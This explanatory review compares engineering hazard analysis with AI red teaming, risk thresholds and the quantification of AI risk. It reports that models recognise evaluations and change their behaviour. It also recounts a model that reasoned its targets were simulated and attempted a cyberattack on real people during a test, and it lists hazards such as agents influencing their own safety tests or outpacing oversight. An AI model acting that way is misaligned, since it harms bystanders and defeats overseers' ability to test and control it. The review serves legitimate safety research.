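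The HAZOP team would have missed other things. If they had applied the guideword "as well as" to the drafting step, they would have recorded that the draft might include an extra drug. They probably wouldn't have guessed that this happens when a patient's notes mention an untreated condition, and they could not have known that it happens in about one such draft in ten. No guideword would easily have led them to the word "difficult".

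A team can also consider every combination in a HAZOP table and still miss some causes. Each row starts with a single deviation, so the team may overlook an accident that needs two at once. If they leave a function out of the system description, all five rows for that function will be missing from the table.

### What AI red teams do in practice

AI red teams also aim for coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation" but seems to aim mainly for a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface". Testers organise their work with detailed lists of attacks and harms. The hospital's testers might use such a list to look for insults or leaked data, but it wouldn't lead them to consider that a prescription can change after lunch. The HAZOP team found that problem by starting from what the system does.

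Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public red-teaming exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Most had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore many kinds of risk. But some testers with little time kept returning to the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

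Reporting was equally uneven. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, and in one of these they released all 38,961 attacks. Every exercise found problems, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with them. None of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model, though the reviewers may have missed such cases, because a developer that abandoned a model after red teaming might never have published anything about it.

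Of the 104 research papers covered by the same review, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A year later, *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming inside organisations, still listed the lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards as a problem.

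Microsoft's practice is more disciplined. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), report on more than 80 operations carried out by October 2024. They advise testers to start with a possible harm and work backwards to how it might happen, not to start with a favourite attack. They also want testers to know where people will use a product, since the same model poses much greater risks summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction.

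For each operation, the team describes the system, the person they are imitating, the weakness and its impact. That person may have no bad intentions. In one case, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot responded to grief or thoughts of self-harm. In another, they examined a whole video application and found a security flaw in an outdated component unrelated to the AI model.

An engineer would recognise much of this, particularly the habit of starting from harm and the attention to the whole system. But the published method doesn't include a list of every function or a record of the possibilities the team considered and ruled out. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, or why it did. Repeating the prompt can help with the first problem. To look for gender bias in an image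 generator, the team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. This gives an estimate of how often a prompt fails, but the product's failure rate also depends on how often people type something similar.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both situations. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

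A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's audits address the effect on its choices more directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it out of 10. Transcripts score 6 or more if awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete choice the model makes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

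A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

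Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a clean red team log may show only how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test. The same problem affects any evidence about a model's behaviour, including the evidence an engineer would want for a safety case. It doesn't affect the guideword table, which the analysts derived from how the hospital's software operates, or tests of the ordinary software around the model. Staff can change a prescription after a draft appears and see whether the software withdraws the draft, regardless of whether the model detects a test. To check the model itself, the hospital can compare lists from everyday use with the prescriptions, but only once the system is running.

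### Using each to improve the other

Feffer and colleagues criticise red teaming, but they found that in every exercise it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those methods were mostly benchmarks, automated toxicity scores and human ratings, so the result doesn't show that red teaming does better than a hazard analysis, though it does show why developers value it. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks measure harms people already know about, whereas their testers could explore new capabilities, for example by asking how a more persuasive model might help a scammer.

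Red teaming is also relatively easy to repeat, especially with automated tools, so developers can track changes from one model to the next. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get past a model's safeguards, was falling slowly. Attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success on each would be about 6.7%:

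1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, and one who learned from each failure would probably do better. A hazard analysis can identify such an attack as possible but can't provide these figures.

Engineers also test their systems and use the results to revise their hazard analysis. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to work similarly, by tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix hasn't caused another. They warn that without these steps, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also want red teams to start before the system is built, by asking what it must never be allowed to do. This kind of red teaming would overlap with hazard analysis, but they argue that most current AI red teaming focuses on finding flaws in finished models.

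The hospital could use its red team's findings in the same way. The hazard analysis has already produced a requirement that every drug on a patient's list must have a current prescription. The testers have now found a situation in which the model breaks it, in about 10% of drafts for patients whose notes mention an untreated condition. If 5% of all patients have such notes, the expected rate is:

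0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

That is one draft in 200, which neither the analysts nor the testers could have worked out alone. The word "difficult" needs a different response, because nobody had listed humiliating a patient as a harm. The hospital has to decide whether humiliation is a harm before anyone can write a requirement about it.

To catch the extra drug, the hospital might add a check that compares the drug names on each draft with the prescriptions. If the testers then repeated their test, 20 drafts without an error would not be enough to show that the check worked. If it had left the error rate at 10%, they would still have about a 12% chance of seeing no errors (0.9²⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate for these patients had fallen below 1%, they would need about 300 drafts in a row without an error.

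## What has systematic hazard analysis found when applied to AI?

Researchers have applied hazard analysis to image generators, a delivery drone and the coding agents that AI companies use internally. Most chose STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method of Leveson's school, because they doubted that older methods would find the accidents they were concerned about.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

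In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts look for ways in which each part of a system, or each step in a process, could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. If the hospital gave a crash of its dose check 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, the result would be:

9 × 2 × 3 = 54

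A wrong ward telephone number on the printed list might score 2, 9 and 3, which also multiply to 54. It would then have the same priority as the first failure, which is far more likely to kill someone.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Critics usually object that both methods trace harm to failed parts, while some accidents happen without any part failing. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer processed the signal as a landing and switched off the thrusters. According to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the craft was 40 metres above the surface at that moment. The vibration was real and the software followed its instructions, so an analyst looking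 only for broken parts could have missed the danger.

Carlucci and colleagues, who studied the use of AI agents inside an AI company, set both methods aside for this reason. They add that a fault tree needs a clear triggering event, whereas people might lose control of an AI system gradually. They also decided against HAZOP because it assumes that every step has a clear intended function and that nothing is working against it.

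FMEA can do better than this complaint suggests if analysts apply it to a process. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They examined preparing the training data, combining several models into a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. They identified 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe actions with STPA.

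FMEA and STPA both led the researchers to a problem they had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups would find the product less useful. The researchers found problems between teams only with STPA, for example when the staff who set the filtering requirements send them to the product team too late. But the same person led both analyses, and the FMEA might have found the delay too if it had included the handover between the teams as a step.

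### From a loss to its causes

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. Analysts first list the losses and hazards (in STPA, a hazard is a state of the system), then invert each hazard to get a constraint. The hospital has already done this for wrong doses.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The hospital's doctor controls the drafting software by requesting, correcting and signing drafts, and gets feedback from the draft on the screen. Managers control the doctor through rules and staffing, and get feedback from incident reports. Each controller also has a process model, its representation of the state of whatever it controls, and the lander's computer had an incorrect one.

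In the third step, analysts take each control action and look for four ways it could lead to a hazard. For the doctor's signature, they might record the following:

- **Not given:** the patient goes home without a list and stops taking a drug.
- **Given:** the doctor signs a list with the wrong dose.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the doctor signs before a blood test that changes the dose.
- **Given for the wrong length of time:** this doesn't apply to a signature, but it would apply to a pause in using the software that ends before anyone has fixed the fault.

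In the last step, analysts work through the control loop to build "loss scenarios", which describe why an unsafe action might happen or why a correct one might not work.

| Where the loop goes wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| The controller has the right information but makes the wrong decision | After 200 correct drafts, the doctor signs without reading |
| The information is wrong or late | The screen shows yesterday's prescriptions |
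| The right instruction doesn't arrive | The doctor rejects a draft, but the rejection never reaches the ward's printer |
| The instruction arrives but has no effect | The software accepts a corrected dose, then restores the old one when it reformats the list |

Each scenario needs a different remedy. For instance, the hospital could plant occasional errors to keep doctors alert, but that would not solve the problem with the printer.

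### A company whose AI writes its code

Barrett and colleagues describe an early application of STPA to frontier AI, which Simon Mylius carried out in 2025. It found causes that less structured methods may miss. Carlucci and colleagues followed in June 2026 with a more extensive analysis of a generic AI company. They worked only from public documents and assumed the company already had reasonable precautions, such as code review, monitoring and limits on what its agents may do.

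Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses from the company's point of view: its intellectual property, its adherence to its own ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue or shareholder value, its compliance with the law, and human control over its infrastructure or code. The list omits deaths, which an aircraft engineer would notice. The researchers treat deaths as losses to society, a higher-level stakeholder, and leave them out to keep the boundary clear. A regulator who commissioned the same study would probably start with different losses.

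The eight hazards, with the first constraint for each, are as follows.

| | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has permissions that its task doesn't require | It may have only the permissions that its current task requires |
| H-2 | The company adopts the agent's work without an effective independent check | An effective independent check must come first |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person | People must have access to data that automated tools alone have not filtered |
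| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | The safeguards must match or exceed both at all times |
| H-5 | The agent works on a problem outside the range for which the company has validated it | The company must define that range and enforce it |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in | Oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety |
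| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data behind its own safety evaluation | The company must keep these independent of the agent |
| H-8 | The company's systems have dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state | The company must not create such dependencies |

Some of these constraints are easier to test than others. For H-6, a company can measure how fast the agent acts and how long its overseers take. One published figure for the delay between the end of an interaction and human review is about 30 minutes. For H-2, someone would first have to define an "effective" check.

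H-4 is the only hazard the full list connects to all six losses, and it has two further constraints. If the safeguards no longer match the model's abilities, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit everything the model did in that period and repair the damage. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

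Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had already added a similar concern to STPA in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Their version has an extra class of loss scenarios, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. They consider this class unique to AI, although IEC 61508 also requires engineers to return to earlier phases after any modification. The difference is probably that a model may change more often than a chemical plant, perhaps several times a year.

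In the company study's control structure, the AI agent changes the code, a software engineer directs the agent, and a safety and security team oversees the work. The analysis found 22 ways that seven control actions could be unsafe. For example, the safety team can stop a running copy of the agent. If the agent is producing harmful output and the team stops it too late or not at all, the company isn't protected. Stopping the agent while it is working normally can also lead to a hazard.

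The team might be late because staff notice the problem but have to wait for approval, or because the warning is still in a queue. A better-behaved model would make the delay matter less often, but only a change to the procedure would shorten it. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios like these, and a second copy sorted them into 35 general types. In some, engineers trust the agent because its past work was good, or two teams each assume the other is watching. In another, a false alarm makes staff slower to act next time.

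### Controls without an owner

The same researchers used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in what AI companies have published about their controls. The method comes from Fleming's (2015) MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, which argues that traditional hazard analysis works best late in development. STECA can start earlier because it needs only a description of who is supposed to control what. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one by combining the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with company risk reports and with Californian and European law.

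From this description they built a table with 21 rows. Each row should name a controller, its action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and technical limits, and much vaguer about who decides. Four actions had nobody to carry them out:

- maintaining the rules on what the model may access
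- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. The documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent or its code, but don't identify who writes and updates those rules.

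Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named safety executive may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to narrow a model's use. This finding looks a little weaker than they suggest, because in another row of their table the same executive may "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is the lack of anyone who can pull back a model already in use, which is also the third item in the list above.

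Carlucci and colleagues stress that a gap in the public record doesn't prove a gap inside a company, which may have an owner for each task and not say so. But they combined documents from several companies, so a gap should mean that none of those documents filled it, and a single company's documents could easily have more gaps.

Controls can also weaken even when they have clear owners and everyone does a reasonable job. The researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects the others. In the first of their four patterns, a single set of company policies shapes the engineers' work, the agent's limits, the code review and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never detected a problem, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision makes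 sense, but together they weaken every layer of protection.

In the second pattern, the change is sudden because the company installs a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. In the third, the agent's earlier code gradually becomes the standard for both human reviews and tests of its later code. In the fourth, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before the code, then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

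Carlucci and colleagues discarded one pattern because it was unrealistic given the precautions they had assumed, and another because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. FRAM is meant for work that analysts have watched, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of the work, so they can't say whether any company's controls are drifting. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no operating data to estimate how likely or severe each one was.

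### When the system under study is a neural network

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, tried to apply STPA to a simulated delivery drone flown by a neural network. The network had learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It had no separate component for avoiding trees, so they couldn't draw its inner workings as a control structure. Instead, they divided the flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then tested a phase on its own, changing the conditions to see when it went wrong.

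One of their hazards was the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. In 20 flights past a single tree in still air, it reached the far side every time, but it also came closer to the tree than the limit allowed. An evaluation that counted only successful flights would have given it a perfect score. With a cluster of three trees, its success rate fell to 90%. Wind made a larger difference:

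| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That seems generous, since the drone broke their own separation limit in still air. If the 95% also comes from 20 flights, one flight failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

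Barrett and colleagues avoided having to analyse the inside of the network by treating the AI as the thing being controlled and a person as the controller. They then went through each part of the control loop and listed ways AI could make control fail. An operator may overestimate what the AI can do and rely on it for a task beyond its abilities. A company may know that it should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so, or it may relax its rules after avoiding accidents for a while only by luck. They produced a table of prompts that other analysts can use.

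They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it easy to apply. They had written the table and invented the agency themselves, so the test wasn't demanding. They didn't compare their approach with other methods, and they left out systems with several AI agents or with AI that modifies its own training.

### Slow work, and different answers

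The lead analyst in the text-to-image study spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total, and these covered only parts of one product. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people, one of whom had designed a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its timetable. Other interviewees said that formal analysis happens mostly where regulation requires it, and that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can blame them for knowing.

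A larger interview study had similar results. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) showed FMEA and STPA to 30 people who manage social and ethical risks at six companies. Participants valued the structure of both methods but doubted that either would work for a model with no defined use. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

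Language models could reduce the labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts an STPA for an engineer to review. For every control action, the software creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a slot, but the model also draws the control structure, and if it leaves out an action, the software creates no slots for that action.

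Tetteh and colleagues point out that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test. They therefore ran STPA on their own tool and derived 29 rules for it. Two strong language models recovered 26 of the rules when asked to analyse the tool's design, and a weaker pair recovered 15. A rule counted as recovered if a search found certain phrases, so these scores measure whether the models raised the right topics, not how well they analysed them. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for LLM-assisted hazard analysis and risk assessment, may make such tools easier to compare.

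Automation doesn't remove the differences between analysts. With models from five vendors, Tetteh's tool identified between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, though some of that variation may reflect differences between the systems. An early version also reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models for parts of all three of their analyses, warn that using them can skew which scenarios people consider.

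None of the studies described here shows that hazard analysis has prevented an accident involving AI. Rismani and colleagues note in the text-to-image study that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate. They compared their predictions with published research, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who question how useful some hazard analysis methods are in general, because it is unclear how professionals use them.

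Senczyszyn and colleagues used their findings to change the drone's training, adding increasingly strong wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Flying the retrained drone past the same tree would be a small but direct test of whether the analysis had made it safer, but they left those results for a later paper.

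## Can AI risk be given a number, and who decides how much is tolerable?

Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards in an AI company but had no data from which to estimate how likely each one was. Even if they had the evidence and method to estimate that people would lose control of the company's AI agents once in 1,000 years, someone would still have to decide whether the company may run that risk. That decision depends on what the people exposed to the danger should have to bear. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of taking over both the estimate and the decision.

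### Starr's division of labour

Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial nuclear power. In Starr's view, a technologist in a democracy works out how large a risk is and leaves the decision about it to society. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts also make the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West use "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk a society or a person will put up with, and "risk threshold" for the level above which somebody must act. The threshold for a particular use should follow from the tolerance.

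They also distinguish individual risk from societal risk. In current usage, individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, and societal risk is the probability of an accident that kills many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant whose small leaks kill one of them every ten years. Another 1,000 people live near a plant that never leaks but explodes once in 10,000 years and kills them all. Each resident of either place has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the plant in a given year, and both plants kill 0.1 people a year on average, but only the second can kill all 1,000 people at once.

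The hospital's language model could create both kinds of risk. A doubled dose usually harms one patient, but if a thousand hospitals use the same model, a faulty update could double doses in all of them overnight.

Starr distinguished between an individual and a societal scale for valuing harm. On the individual scale, each further day of disability counts as worse than the day before, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the societal scale, which protects the regime, while democracies use a mixture. Khlaaf and Myers West see the militarism in US policy on AI as a shift towards the autocratic scale. But democracies also set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people, so concern about very large accidents is not evidence of such a shift.

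Some people would rather judge AI against average human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this for safety-critical uses because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The hospital would still need to consider the comparison, because if doctors make more dangerous errors when they write the lists themselves, rejecting the software would also lead to deaths. But again, the software could do well on average and much worse for transplant patients.

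### Who set the nuclear limits?

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year for the risk from a nuclear plant. That is 100 deaths per million people a year, about the same as the everyday risks people normally accept. Designers would aim for a much lower figure to allow for errors in their estimates. Because the danger falls mainly on people who live near the plant, Starr also wanted them to receive compensating benefits, paid for as a cost of running the plant.

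The abstract gives the lower target as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat this in a footnote. The two figures don't match:

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01

A rate of 0.1 deaths per million is 10⁻⁷. The abstract also describes the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The University of Delaware's *Risk Comparisons for Involuntary Risks*, which uses figures from 1980, puts the annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 455,000 and in a Californian earthquake at 1 in 588,000. A hundredth of either is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸. If 300 million people were exposed, a rate of 10⁻⁸ would mean 3 deaths a year, and 10⁻⁷ would mean 30.

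Khlaaf and Myers West write that the US set its safety thresholds largely through broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969) describes a less orderly process, in which society reached acceptable balances by trial, error and correction. In an article reprinted in *Risk* (Kunreuther, 1982), Starr and Chris Whipple, both of the Electric Power Research Institute, observed that Congress had rarely defined an acceptable level of risk, except in a few cases where it demanded no risk at all. More often it told agencies to protect people from "unreasonable" risks, and a few people in the agencies and on committees decided what that meant.

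In May 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a committee of expert advisers recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider numerical safety goals and that Congress be asked for its views on them. The NRC later adopted such goals, but told its staff to use them when developing regulations and not when deciding on individual licences.

The nuclear precedent therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Khlaaf and Myers West make. Technologists proposed many of the numbers, and the public took part mostly through its representatives, if at all. But a public authority, not the company that wanted to run the reactor, made the final decision.

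### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West call the replacement of established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives "safety revisionism". They say it allows AI to be used in the military under lower safety standards. For example, they quote developers who want to show that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", a phrase that specifies neither a probability nor what counts as a catastrophe.

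Khlaaf and Myers West offer thinner evidence about motives. To show that AI companies use a race with China to justify weaker safety, they cite press reports about lobbying and opinion articles, including one co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These sources show that people in the industry wanted the US to stay ahead, but not that any company chose a looser threshold for that reason. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat AI companies and AI safety organisations as one group with one tolerance for risk. But Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose work is AI safety research, want the reliability of humanity's survival to keep rising without limit, a stricter standard than any aviation authority sets.

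They also quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and praised reliable power plants. They argue that AI researchers made it possible to do both by separating the word "safety" from its engineering meaning, in which reliable power plants are a safety achievement. The observation about the speech is good, but they have no evidence that Vance would have spoken differently if AI researchers had kept the engineering meaning.

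Their case is strongest for military systems, because the armed forces already had standards to depart from. MIL-STD-882E, for instance, specifies what level of risk is acceptable. When the Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI, the task force assessed the models' capabilities instead of starting from such standards. Its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, however, had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. For a civilian chatbot, there was no earlier threshold for a company to lower.

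### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

The most developed attempts to quantify AI risk concern cybercrime. In 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, modelled how criminals could misuse AI for cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues explain that this kind of model breaks an attack into steps, assigns each step a probability and combines the probabilities into an estimate of the whole risk. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and decades of records of real attacks provide a basis for the numbers.

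Here is a simplified version with made-up figures. Criminals try to lock hospitals out of their patient records and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then reaching the records | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of locking them before anyone notices | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 30 |
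| Damage at $2 million per attack | $20 million | $60 million |

In this example, AI adds 20 successful attacks and $40 million of damage a year. The model also shows where a defence would help. Halving the chance of getting in would halve the damage, and so would halving the chance of reaching the records, which might be cheaper. But errors in the probabilities multiply, so if each of the three were twice as high as the analysts think, there would be eight times as many successful attacks. The effect of AI on each step is probably the hardest input to estimate, because criminals carried out most of the recorded attacks without it.

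Nuclear engineers use a larger version of this method, called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with initiating events, such as a broken pipe, and trace what happens after each one as every protective system either works or fails. They then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a release of radiation. To do the same for an AI system, analysts would need a nearly complete list of initiating events, a failure rate for each safeguard, and an account of which safeguards can fail together.

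Even with good data on parts, a risk estimate depends on what the analysts assume. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that nuclear risk studies assume plants always comply with safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. The studies also assume that plants have no design problems, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they have in practice. An AI company would make the same error if it calculated its risk as though staff always read the alerts from its monitoring system.

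Where records are missing, analysts can ask experts. In a typical procedure, each expert gives a range for each quantity, reads the others' reasons and then revises the estimate. The analyst still has to combine the answers. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 20. The geometric mean, a common alternative that averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200. The choice of average changes the result about 160-fold, and neither average resolves the experts' disagreement.

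Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how such judgements go wrong inside companies. The first estimate people hear pulls later ones towards it, and a team that wants to release a product has a reason to call its risks manageable. They propose that ordinary businesses using AI replace direct guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as how often security incidents have happened. The hospital could use these to check its supplier's claims. But a score made up of these factors is not a probability, so nobody could compare it with a limit such as 10⁻⁴ a year.

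### Why loss of control resists the same treatment

Carlucci and colleagues concluded that this kind of modelling fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no established way to divide the path to losing control into steps with probabilities. No catastrophic case has ever happened, so there is no historical rate. Tests of a model's propensities, meaning how inclined it is to misbehave when it can, are still too immature to provide the missing figures. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the conclusion does not come from a general objection to numbers.

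A record with no catastrophes does contain some information, but very little. Suppose companies had used AI agents to write their code for three years without a catastrophe. If the true rate were one a year, the chance of three quiet years would be:

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above about one catastrophe a year. Even that assumes next year's agents are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

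This makes Starr's division of labour harder to apply. Starr and Whipple cite a study in which people disagreed about nuclear power mostly because they had different beliefs about how likely an accident was, not because they had different values. If people disagree about AI for the same reason, a public vote on how much risk to tolerate would not settle the main dispute. Starr and Whipple also thought a numerical limit needs a standard of proof, so that everyone knows what evidence would show that a technology meets the limit. They left the final judgement of that evidence to the regulator.

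People also make some value judgements before they decide how much risk is tolerable, such as which losses to count. Carlucci and colleagues' list of losses leaves out deaths, so a risk estimate built on it could be accurate and still omit what the public cares about most.

### A tiny probability and an unlimited loss

The "limitlessly great" risk that Hendrycks and Mazeika attribute to existential catastrophe gives no way to rank a reckless plan below a cautious one. A finite but enormous severity causes nearly as much trouble. Suppose an analyst counts everyone who might ever live and puts the number at 10¹⁶. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then costs 10 million lives on average:

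10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁷

Almost any other effect of the decision becomes irrelevant, although nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion.

Starr and Whipple found a similar problem with individual deaths. The value that people place on avoiding their own death grows without limit as death becomes certain, yet people accept small risks every day. Starr and Whipple concluded that multiplying probability by cost is the wrong model for how people view a risk to their own lives, but that society can still assign a finite cost to small risks.

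Starr and Whipple also repeat an example that shows why average deaths are not enough to judge a risk. Small accidents killed about 2 million people a year worldwide, or 4 billion over 2,000 years, and society carried on because births replaced the deaths. A single accident that killed 4 billion people, then the whole population of the world, would be unacceptable even if it happened only once in 2,000 years, although the average number of deaths per year would be the same. Richard Zeckhauser argued that deaths in one large accident cost society less per person because fewer survivors are affected. Starr and Whipple replied that this ignores the value people place on the continuation of their family, an objection that applies even more strongly to the continuation of humanity.

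The ALARP rule, under which an operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it gains, works badly with an infinite loss. Any measure that lowered the probability at all would have an infinite benefit, so no cost could be too high. With a finite loss, the rule at least allows comparisons. Suppose a measure would cut the annual chance of extinction from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the average number of deaths avoided each year is:

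0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

At $10 million per death avoided, the benefit is $80 billion a year. The company would have to adopt the measure even if it cost somewhat more than that, which few companies could afford.

But ALARP applies only to risks below the unacceptable region, so someone must first decide where that region begins. A cap on probability sets that boundary without multiplying probability by severity. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's individual risk per year is at least the annual probability of extinction. Starr's figures for nuclear power can serve as an illustration.

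| Annual chance of extinction | Average deaths per year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Starr's upper bound) | 800,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 10 million (the target if "0.1 per million" is right) | 800 | 1 in 100,000 |
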